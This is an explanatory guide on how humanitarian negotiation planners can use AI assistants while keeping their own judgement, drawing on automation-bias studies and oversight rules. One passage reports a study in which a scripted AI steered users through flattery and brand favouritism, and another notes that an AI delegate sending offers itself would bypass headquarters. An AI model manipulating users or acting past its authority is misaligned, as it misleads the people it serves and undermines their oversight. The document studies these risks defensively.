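Suppose a decision aid has advised on 100 comparable negotiations. Its recommendations worked out in 90 of them, and planners' own choices would have worked out in 75. It now recommends conceding part of the red line, which rules out paying wages in rations and giving aid to armed personnel. For the first month, unarmed guards who unload the trucks would receive rations as wages. The planner suspects that these guards would sell the food but can't prove it.

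What the planner should do depends on which consideration they put first.

| Consideration | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| The better record | Supports the concession, unless a wrong concession would do more than nine times the harm of a needless refusal |
| Catching errors | Checks the claims behind the recommendation, such as whether the donor would allow it, and supports it if they hold up |
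| Local knowledge | Opposes it only if they know something that the aid did not consider and that outweighs its record |
| Answerability | Supports it only if they can give the refugees' committee reasons that concern this camp |
| Unaided skill | Works through the decision before the meeting, whichever way it goes, so that they can respond if the Commander changes the terms |

Whichever option the planner chooses, they should recommend the offer rather than make it, because only headquarters can move a red line. A delegate that could send the offer directly would bypass both the planner and headquarters.

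Headquarters should then check whether the aid's record covers effects beyond single negotiations. A red line applies to every camp where the organisation works. If the organisation gives guards food as payment in one camp, commanders elsewhere may hear about it and demand the same. A concession could therefore count as a success in this negotiation and still make later ones harder. A record of single negotiations can't show that a general policy, such as the Red Cross's ban on military escorts, is mistaken. Unless the aid has also been right about these wider effects, its 90% record is weak evidence for crossing the line.

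The case is hardest when the record includes the effects on other camps, the checks find no error, and the planner's suspicion about the guards is no stronger than the rumour in the earlier example. The planner can then no longer justify refusing on the grounds that it leads to better decisions. Answerability is the only justification left, and the refugees would go hungry while the planner looked for reasons.

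The planner should still look for reasons that don't depend on the decision aid's record, because they may be easy to find. They could ask the refugees' committee whether it would accept a month of rations for the unloaders in return for earlier deliveries. Its agreement would be such a reason, although its members may not feel free to speak while the guards control the camp. If the planner finds no such reason, headquarters could still follow the aid, but it should tell the committee so and take responsibility for the choice, rather than ask the planner to sign the concession as their own judgement.

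## Routines for a single decision

A planner who owes the refugees' committee reasons specific to this camp has to work them out before the meeting. An assistant can either help with that work or replace it, depending largely on the order in which the planner does things and what they ask the assistant for. Researchers have tried several ways of keeping people thinking while they use an aid, mostly with members of the public doing short online tasks. The results are mixed but give some guidance for planning a negotiation.

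### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they accept an aid's output. Doctors used such steps long before AI, such as working through a checklist or ruling out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. The idea is that people mostly judge by habit and think carefully only when something makes them. Showing an explanation with the aid's answer doesn't break the habit of accepting the answer if people barely read the explanation.

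*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they had to press a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it, depending on the design.

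| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient to remove, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Rating of how complex the system was (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

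The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ reliably, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

Overall accuracy did not improve either. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people with a forcing step picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. They gained 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lost about five on the other three quarters, and the two nearly cancelled out. (The five-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be partly noise.)

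People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people resisted wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chose its tools by staff preference would probably choose badly. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to tolerate more effort than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand it.

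Buçinca and her co-authors also tested whether forcing helped everyone equally. They split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of people high in this trait who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who like to think. However, both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the gap may be smaller than their conclusion suggests.

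### Mixed results from later tests

Forcing has failed in a setting closer to the camp. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Judging what a patient may do is more like judging a militia commander than comparing rice and broccoli. A pause helps only if the person has enough knowledge or evidence to use during it, and in such cases they may not.

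Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing AI-written plans, as a planner does with an assistant's proposal. Their 214 participants assessed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or needless extra steps. Before their final assessment, some participants had to pick a step and work out what the AI had assumed. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

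People who looked for assumptions accepted the faulty plans least often, and people who imagined a failure accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Imagining a failure may therefore do nothing, or even distract people from the error, although it sounds like the more searching exercise.

The published results also contradict each other. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the odds of an accurate assessment in the assumptions group were only 0.45 times those in the control group. That analysis reverses the ranking of all four groups. In it, people were also more accurate on the plans with errors, whereas in the unadjusted figures they were less accurate. Such a complete reversal suggests that one analysis has accuracy coded backwards. If the coding mistake is in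 the adjusted analysis, looking for assumptions was clearly better than doing nothing, but the study as published can't establish this.

Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people think aloud as they worked. When they had to answer a question about the plan, participants often went back to the source material, even if they had hardly looked at it before. One noticed that the AI's plan relied on information that wasn't in the source. A forcing question may help planners most by sending them back to the minutes.

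### When an explanation is cheaper than the work

People who see an AI's reasons often fail to notice when they are bad, as the experiments on reliance showed, so explanations have not replaced forcing in the way designers often hoped. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* gives a convincing reason. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so many people skipped the check. To check an AI's reasons for its answer to a reading question, for example, a person has to read the passage, and by then they could answer the question themselves.

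Five experiments with 731 people tested this idea using mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighted route made no reliable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers.
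- In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted, because following a highlighted line was much easier than searching the whole maze.
- When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they had no explanation. Following the words on the maze took too much effort.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
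- In a separate test, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

An explanation is therefore likely to help when using it to check the answer takes clearly less effort than working the answer out, and when the person has enough reason to care. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two further experiments that tried to combine explanations with forcing by leaving out part of the explanation. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full ones worked better. Where an explanation already makes errors easy to see, hiding part of it seems to do more harm than good.

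In the mazes, every wrong explanation was visibly wrong, because a route can't pass through a wall. In planning, an assistant that is wrong about the Commander's motive can still give three paragraphs of sensible reasons with no visible mistake. To test them, the planner has to weigh the same documents they would need to form their own view. But when the assistant claims that the Commander refused an offer in his second conversation, it can quote the sentence from the minutes, and the planner can quickly compare the two. Planners should therefore ask for passages more often than for reasons.

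### Warnings that say where to look

A less demanding approach is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute had earlier found that people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, they tested warnings in three experiments in a medical setting. In the first, they told participants how often the AI's recommendations were wrong, worded either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error protected people better. Since "right 75% of the time" and "wrong one time in four" contain the same information, a warning can lose much of its force through wording alone.

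A warning may also work better when it appears next to the doubtful answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a conversation with an AI and alerts the user to manipulation, including flattery and favouritism towards a brand. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a work presentation using an AI scripted to steer them.

| Help that participants received | Followed the steered recommendations |
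|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning at the moment of manipulation | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a written response required | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning at the moment of manipulation made a reliable difference. Briefing people beforehand did not, with or without a forcing step. There is no evidence here that requiring a written response helped, but the difference between 63.0% and 53.7% is too small to show that it did harm.

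The warnings seem to have worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged only 4% of flattering messages, and they followed the AI's recommendation 77% of the time when it flattered them. Planners who are sure they would notice an assistant flattering them are probably wrong.

With about 30 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures also cover only recommendations that people had reason to resist, so they can't show whether the warnings put people off good advice too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that repeated warnings lose their effect, though more slowly if their appearance varies, and that people ignore warnings more often when the warnings interrupt another task.

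Unlike a recommendation, a warning that marks a doubtful answer directs the planner's attention and leaves the conclusion to them. Planners can get something similar without special software by asking an assistant which parts of their work they should recheck.

### A routine for the camp

The evidence supports a routine in which the planner forms a view, uses the assistant to test it, and then explains the result without help. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar sequence for accountants: an independent estimate, AI output linked to its sources, a structured check and a written human conclusion. They have not tested it on people and say they can't claim it improves judgement. The routine for planners is also untested as a whole, though some parts have more support than others.

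| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down interests, likely agreements and red lines before opening the assistant | Tested in negotiation without AI; tested in other fields with AI, with mixed results |
| Ask the assistant what the notes leave out, not for a plan | Untested as a separate step |
| Trace each consequential claim to its source | Tested in other fields |
| Ask for the strongest case against the plan | Tested in other fields without AI |
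| Record each change and the reason for it | Untested |
| Brief a colleague without the screen | Tested in other fields as an aid to memory; untested as a check on a plan |

The sample entries below are invented to show what each step might produce.

The planner starts by reading the documents and writing half a page:

- Interests: food reaches the most malnourished people; staff are safe; armed groups elsewhere still see the organisation as neutral.
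- Likely agreements: both sides want food quickly, and both accept that the Commander controls the entrance.
- Red lines: no rations as wages, and no aid to armed personnel. To ask headquarters: does the ban on transfers to people linked to the militia cover the guards' relatives?
- Best guess about the Commander: he wants rations mainly to keep his guards loyal (about 60% sure).
- What would change this guess: signs that he is afraid of them, or that he profits from selling food.

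In negotiation research that supports this step, Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler showed in 2001 that the first offer pulls the final price towards it. The pull disappeared when recipients concentrated on their own target or on the other side's limits. An assistant's draft can pull in the same way, though it is not an opponent's offer, and a planner with written aims has something to compare it with. In the earlier experiment in which people wrote with AI, those who committed to a position first also kept their ability to reason unaided. Nobody has tested this step with the camp case, because no group in the camp experiment had to write anything before using the assistant.

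Next, the planner gives the assistant the documents and the notes on interests, agreements and red lines, and asks which issues, people or documents the notes leave out. The planner also asks what a negotiator would need to know that the documents don't mention, since assistants rarely point out missing information unprompted. They tell the assistant not to propose a deal.

The message should leave out the planner's guess about the Commander's motive, because an assistant given the planner's view may simply agree with it. It should also leave out anything too sensitive to share, such as the local contact's note, which the planner has to add back by hand afterwards. A useful reply might list the neighbouring community's petition, overnight food storage, and who commands the guards after dark. The planner then rereads the petition and adds it to the issues.

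The growing sheet in the camp experiment also flagged gaps, but it had several other features, so the experiment can't show what flagging them contributed.

The planner then needs to check only the consequential claims that the plan depends on. A claim is consequential if an error in it could breach a red line, endanger someone or embarrass the planner in front of the Commander.

| Claim by the assistant | What the source contains | What the planner does |
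|---|---|---|
| The Commander agreed that the organisation may choose the workers | In the minutes of the second conversation, he says that he will think about it | Deletes the claim and prepares to raise the matter again |
| Donor rules forbid rations for the guards' relatives | The compliance sheet bars transfers to people linked to the militia but doesn't mention relatives | Asks headquarters before making or refusing any such offer |
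| The Commander mainly wants recognition | Several passages fit, and several fit other motives | Treats it as a guess and rings the field officer |

The last row calls for a different kind of check from the others. Huang and colleagues separate work that someone can check by tracing or recalculating, such as the date and terms of a loan, from work that requires a judgement, such as whether a manager's email is credible evidence that new financing is coming. Opening the source settles the first kind, but for the second it only shows what the judgement is based on. They also tested a search tool on 1,406 pages of banks' annual reports. The right page was among the first three results for all 18 figures they looked for, but they caution that finding the page does not verify the figure on it. Similarly, a planner who sees that a citation leads to the right minutes still has to read the sentence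 it cites.

Once there is a draft plan, the planner looks for the best argument against it. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed in 1984 that people judged evidence on controversial subjects more evenly if they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way had it found the opposite. Telling people to be fair and unbiased helped much less. The people who asked themselves this question did the thinking themselves, so the planner should write down one objection before asking the assistant for more.

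How the planner words the request matters too, because Okumura's models raised more doubts when asked for scrutiny than when asked for advice. The planner can therefore start a new conversation, present the plan as a colleague's, and ask for the strongest case that it will fail. Suppose the plan lets the guards' relatives receive rations if they are malnourished. The assistant might object that guards could register relatives who don't exist and sell the extra food. The planner can't rule this out, so they change the plan to require every relative to attend the nutritional assessment in person.

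An assistant will produce a case against any plan, including a good one, so an objection alone is not evidence that the plan is bad. An objection matters if it points to something the planner can check or prevent. If it rests only on general claims about militias, the planner can note it and move on.

Throughout, the planner keeps a short record of what changed and why:

- Added the petition to the issues. It was in the file but missing from the notes. (Assistant)
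- Deleted the Commander's supposed agreement about workers. The minutes don't support it. (Own check)
- Required relatives to attend the assessment in person, to prevent false registrations. (Assistant's objection)
- Kept loyalty as the best guess about his motive, although the assistant preferred recognition. No passage settles it, and the field officer is due to call back. (Own judgement)

The record should include accepted advice as well as rejected advice, so that accepting is not the easier option. The record also helps the planner answer the refugees' committee later, because it separates the reasons that concern the camp from the points the planner accepted only because the assistant made them. If the only reason given is "the assistant recommended it", a reason is still missing.

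Finally, the planner closes the laptop and explains the plan to a colleague for ten minutes. The colleague asks what the Commander might ask: why his men should work for nothing, why the existing lists aren't good enough, and what the organisation will do if he insists on an escort. The planner should also be able to say what would make them change the offer. Wherever the planner gets stuck, they return to the documents, not to the assistant's summary.

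Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found in 2006 that students who tried to recall a text remembered more of it a week later than students who reread it, although the rereaders were more confident. That is good evidence that a briefing from memory will help the planner remember the plan. Nobody has tested whether it also exposes weak plans, but it recreates the conditions of the meeting better than any other step in the routine.

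With a file the size of the camp's, the whole routine might take two and a half to three hours. It is worth doing for offers that come near a red line or would be hard to withdraw, but the planner can skip it for a request to move the meeting by a day.

### Whether answering first hardens a mistake

Writing down a view makes it harder to correct if it is wrong, because people defend what they have already decided. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept an AI's suggestion when it contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, clinicians reading knee scans and endoscopy videos committed to an answer first, and they also tended to keep wrong answers despite good advice. Huang and colleagues accept that an accountant's own first error can become an anchor.

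The meal experiment gives a rough idea of when this cost outweighs the benefit. Its forcing steps gained about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. If the AI is wrong in a share *w* of cases, forcing improves overall accuracy only when

19 × *w* > 5 × (1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above about 21%. That experiment's AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the gain was bound to be small. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, forcing of this kind would lower the total number of correct decisions. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could easily be true of a red line and is unlikely to be true of a delivery schedule. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the strongest forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

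The numbers come from laypeople choosing ingredients, so the thresholds for planners could be quite different. Still, these results make it hard to defend a rule that planners must always answer first.

Some details of the routine should also reduce the hardening of a first guess. The planner writes a guess with a probability and a list of what would change it, which is easier to abandon than a conclusion. The pathologists who were more confident in their first estimates relied on the AI less, so it is worth recording doubt honestly. Asking for gaps mostly brings additions, which the planner can accept without admitting a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, but here the planner has asked for the advice. None of these details has been tested separately.

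A planner who knows very little about a region may make a nearly worthless first guess, and writing half a page of it could get in the way. They might do better to write only the interests and red lines, which they do know, and ask a colleague or the assistant for two or three competing accounts of the Commander before forming a view.

### When checks become a formality

Under time pressure, people can complete any of these steps without thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in their logs without thinking. They can write "interests: deliver aid safely" in ten seconds, ask for objections and not read them, and fill in the record afterwards. Huang and colleagues warn that mandatory verification can become ceremonial, and that an organisation can document its process well and still make poor judgements.

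A supervisor can't easily tell how engaged people are when they decide with a machine's help. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, point out that no simple method exists for assessing this, and propose developing a questionnaire for people to rate their own engagement. That could be useful in research, but in an office it would soon become one more form to fill in, and people who weren't paying attention may not know it.

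It is easier to ask for entries that someone can't produce without doing the work. A planner can write "Checked against minutes" without opening them, but has to find the Commander's exact words to copy them. A colleague can then check one random entry against its source in two minutes. The briefing is even harder to fake, because the colleague can ask about something that isn't in the notes.

Keeping the number of checks small should help too. In the study of AI-written plans, people had to examine only one step for hidden assumptions, but on average they examined more. When Ghosh and colleagues combined both kinds of question, people rated the combination more helpful than either kind alone, but it didn't reliably reduce over-reliance. An organisation that responds to every failure by adding a question will probably end up with a form that feels thorough but that people fill in without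 thinking.

### With an hour's notice

Sometimes the Commander agrees to meet in an hour. Most people can read the camp file in about half an hour, so the planner can still read all of it:

- 30 minutes: read the documents, starting with the minutes and the compliance sheet.
- 5 minutes: write down the red lines, the bottom line and one guess about what the Commander wants.
- 5 minutes: ask the assistant what the notes leave out.
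- 10 minutes: check the two or three claims that could breach a red line or that the planner will say aloud to the Commander.
- 10 minutes: explain the plan to a colleague, by phone if necessary.

This version drops the case against the plan and most of the record, relying instead on the colleague's questions and a few words in the margin. The planner still reads the file, because otherwise they would have nothing to compare the assistant's answers with. If the file is too long, the planner can read the direct records and use the assistant to find relevant passages in the rest, then read those passages rather than a summary.

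Planners won't have time to check everything, but they can turn an unchecked claim into a question, which does little harm if the assistant was wrong. For example, they can ask the Commander what he has decided about the workers since he last spoke to the field officer, instead of thanking him for agreeing that the organisation may choose them.

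## Routines and rules that keep judgement in use over time

A planner can follow a careful routine for one difficult negotiation, but keeping it up is harder by the fortieth, when the assistant has rarely been wrong and nobody has asked to see the notes for months. Airlines, process plants and airports have worked with reliable machines for much longer, and some of their practices would suit a negotiation team.

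### Working without the aid

The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Thirty years earlier, Bainbridge had similarly proposed that control-room operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator where that was impossible. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of set responses.

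The evidence that regular practice preserves skill is mostly correlational. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found in 2010 that airline pilots who had recently flown more by hand controlled a simulated aircraft better, especially its speed. But pilots who like flying by hand may both do more of it and be better at it.

People probably need more practice working unaided when the aid does more of the work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids with different degrees of automation and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated one. A team whose assistant drafts whole plans will probably need more of this practice than a team that uses it to find passages.

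For planners, the skills most at risk seem to be recall and noticing what is missing, so those are the ones to practise. A team can use the files of closed cases, where a mistake harms nobody:

- With the assistant off, each planner writes the counterpart's Iceberg and lists what the file doesn't contain, then compares both with a colleague's version and with what the team learned later.
- The planner puts the file away and says who made each important claim and how that person knew.
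- A colleague plays the counterpart for twenty minutes and changes one of the terms halfway through.

Each planner could also prepare one real but minor negotiation a quarter without the assistant, such as a change to the delivery schedule. Planners already get some of this practice in cases where the documents are too sensitive to share. Recruits need more of it, because the experiments on learning found the clearest harm among beginners. For their first few months, they could write their own analysis of every case before consulting the assistant.

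If the exercises take a day and the unaided negotiation takes two days longer than usual, each planner spends about 5% of a quarter on practice. The better the assistant, the more a team gives up by going without it in a live negotiation, so a team with a very good assistant should do most of its practice on closed cases.

### Training on the aid's failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied 23 engineering students running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

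In the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups overlooked it at about the same rate (22% and 18%), probably because the warned students had learned the same lesson from the first failure. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, and the training made no difference. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same Berlin group, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

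When an automated tool fails, people seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A negotiation team would therefore have to practise on each kind of mistake its assistant makes. In one exercise, the assistant's summary could report "I will think about it" as an agreement. In another, it could leave out the neighbouring community's petition. In a third, it could confidently explain the Commander's motive on the basis of one ambiguous line.

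Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 students on a similar simulation. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. The experimenters had told everyone always to cross-check, so seeing one failure reduced errors in a way that the instruction alone had not. But only 11 people made the error in total, and the longest sessions lasted about two hours, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last for months.

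Five of those 11 had opened all the information that contradicted the aid, but four of the five seem to have looked at it without taking it in, so more checking wouldn't have helped them. The single-decision routine has planners copy out the exact words behind a claim, which may guard against this.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments mostly support this. Experiencing failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and it helped only with the kind of failure people had already seen. Training also assumes that people can do the job themselves. The students in both experiments spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand before using the aid, and a recruit who has never built an Iceberg is unlikely to spot a bad one.

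Failure training can also make people trust an aid too little. In Reichenbach and colleagues' longer sessions, students who saw an early failure still trusted the aid less than the other students did, even after it made fifteen correct diagnoses in a row. They checked slightly more of the relevant information (97.4%, compared with 92.0%) and did not take detectably longer, so their lower trust did little harm. It would do more harm if planners stopped using an assistant altogether after seeing it fail.

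### Planted errors

Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Security agencies respond by projecting fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and learn at once whether they caught each fake, and managers can measure the detection rate.

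Tests with planted errors work only if someone uses the results. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration's data from these tests were incomplete and that the agency wasn't making full use of them.

In a negotiation team, a colleague could test whether the planner checks the assistant's summary by altering one consequential claim in a copy before the planner sees it. The colleague records the change in advance and reveals it at the briefing, before the plan leaves the team. In live cases, the change should not involve red lines, since a planted error that someone forgot to remove could end up in an offer. Closed cases avoid this danger, but planners know they are exercises and will probably check more carefully than usual.

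The practice could also damage trust between colleagues. It will probably last longer if managers see only the team's total and planners take turns planting the errors.

### Logs and debriefs

A log of disagreements gives planners a record of where the assistant goes wrong, which they usually lack. The log is useful only if it includes each planner's own answer, dated before they saw the assistant's. Otherwise, a planner who copied the assistant and one who reached the same conclusion independently would leave identical entries.

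Planners also have to write down their forecasts beforehand. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving the events that happened higher probabilities than they had. Likewise, a planner who learns that the Commander refused an offer may feel that they expected it all along, and see nothing to learn from it.

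In a debrief, the team compares the written forecast with what happened and asks what evidence should have changed the forecast. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefed teams and individuals did about 0.67 standard deviations better than those without a debrief. That effect is large, but it covers many kinds of task and is weak evidence about judgements whose outcomes arrive months later. A debrief takes only an hour per negotiation, but a team is most likely to skip it after a bad week, when it would probably learn most.

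### One quarter's log

Suppose four planners prepare 12 negotiations in a quarter. For each one, they choose five questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether the minutes record an agreement or whether the counterpart will accept an offer by a given date. They write their own answers before seeing the assistant's. Of the 60 answers, 44 match the assistant's and 16 don't. By the end of the quarter, documents or events have settled 12 of the 16 disagreements.

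| What the planner did | Planner's first answer was right | Assistant was right | Not yet settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Switched to the assistant's | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The planners ended up right in 8 of the 12 settled disagreements. They would have been right in 7 if they had always followed the assistant and in 5 if they had never followed it. With so few cases, the true share of disagreements in which the assistant is right could be anywhere between 28% and 85%, at 95% confidence, so the log can't show whether these planners should rely on it more or less.

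It also doesn't show whether the 44 answers on which they agreed are correct, since both could be wrong. Suppose the team rechecks ten of them at random against the sources and finds one error. The 44 answers could then contain anywhere from one to 17 shared errors.

The forecasts have the same problem. A common way to score one is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. A planner who says 70% each time and is right 70% of the time averages 0.21. Over twelve forecasts, chance typically moves that average by about 0.05 in either direction, which is enough to hide the planner's skill.

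If a team catches two of four planted errors, the sample is too small to measure its vigilance. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would take about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it. At four a quarter, each set of 80 would take five years. Several teams could pool their figures, but a single team should treat planted errors as practice.

The log is much better at showing what kind of mistake the assistant makes than how often it makes it. Suppose that in three of the five disagreements where the planner was right, the assistant had reported a conditional remark as a firm commitment. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they justify checking every reported commitment from then on. The team can also use them in its next failure exercise.

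Managers should not set a target for how often planners disagree with the tool. Planners would meet it by disputing trivial points, and a quarter may have few disagreements simply because the cases were easy. Even with a perfect log, the team couldn't tell whether a concession was worth the loss of neutrality.

### Who may approve a concession

CCHN already leaves red lines to the negotiator's superiors and advises consulting headquarters at the bottom line. When a planner uses an automated assistant, it matters more that the people giving those approvals think the proposal through separately. In Skitka's study, pairs who monitored the same simulated aircraft together made as many errors as people working alone. If headquarters puts the planner's proposal to the same assistant, it may repeat the same mistake.

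| Concession in the camp | Who approves it | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Different unloading hours (above the bottom line) | The planner | A note of the planner's own reasons |
| Rations for guards' relatives (at the bottom line) | Headquarters, after a second planner has reviewed it | The second planner's view, written from the direct records before seeing the proposal |
| Rations as the guards' wages (across the red line) | The directors | Reasons specific to this camp, and the likely effect on other camps |

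The assistant is not in the middle column because, if a message from it could count as approval, nobody would be accountable for the concession. It can still supply arguments to anyone. Requiring a person's approval causes delay, which is serious when people are hungry. Headquarters can reduce the delay by promising an answer within a day and by letting the planner agree in the meantime to something easily reversed, such as a single delivery on the existing terms.

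### What peacemaking and humanitarian bodies ask for

Some organisations had set their own rules before 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross had an AI policy by late 2024. Its adviser Pierrick Devidal described humanitarian organisations at that time as struggling to find effective safeguards, and his *Trying to square the circle* (2024) drew lessons from writing the policy. Dialogue Action's report *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), based on roundtables with mediators and technologists, recommended training peacebuilders in AI, including how to write prompts. Such training teaches people to work with an AI assistant, but a team would still need the exercises above to keep working well without one.

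In March 2026, the Finnish peace foundation CMI published *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, a set of ten principles that commit it to using AI only where it demonstrably adds value, and to supporting human decisions without determining them. In May, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy published *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* (2026), a guide for aid workers with practical advice and an 11-question checklist. According to the guide, 75% of humanitarian practitioners use AI tools regularly for work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy.

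An outsider could check some of these demands and not others.

| Demand | Source | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI only where it demonstrably adds value | CMI | Whether the organisation has compared work with and without it |
| AI supports decisions and doesn't determine them | CMI | Nothing directly; dated first notes are partial evidence |
| Be ready to stop using AI | CMI | Whether anyone set a condition for stopping in advance |
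| Name a person accountable for the outcome | Humanitarian Leadership Academy | The name on the file, though not whether that person had real control |
| Document every override | Humanitarian Leadership Academy | Whether a log exists, though not what people left out of it |
| Make overriding easy | Humanitarian Leadership Academy | Whether rejecting advice takes more steps than accepting it |
| Let affected people challenge a decision | Humanitarian Leadership Academy | Whether the refugees have a channel, and what became of their complaints |

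The requirements that most directly concern judgement are the hardest to check, so an organisation could meet every checkable requirement while its planners copied their Icebergs from the assistant.

Under the Academy's guide, staff record overrides, but a team should log accepted advice too. The guide's claim that checking a finding always takes less time than acting on a flawed one would waste ignores how unlikely some findings are to be wrong. The checklist also includes the question of who trained the model and on what data, but a planner using a commercial assistant can seldom find out what data was used.

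### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

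These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

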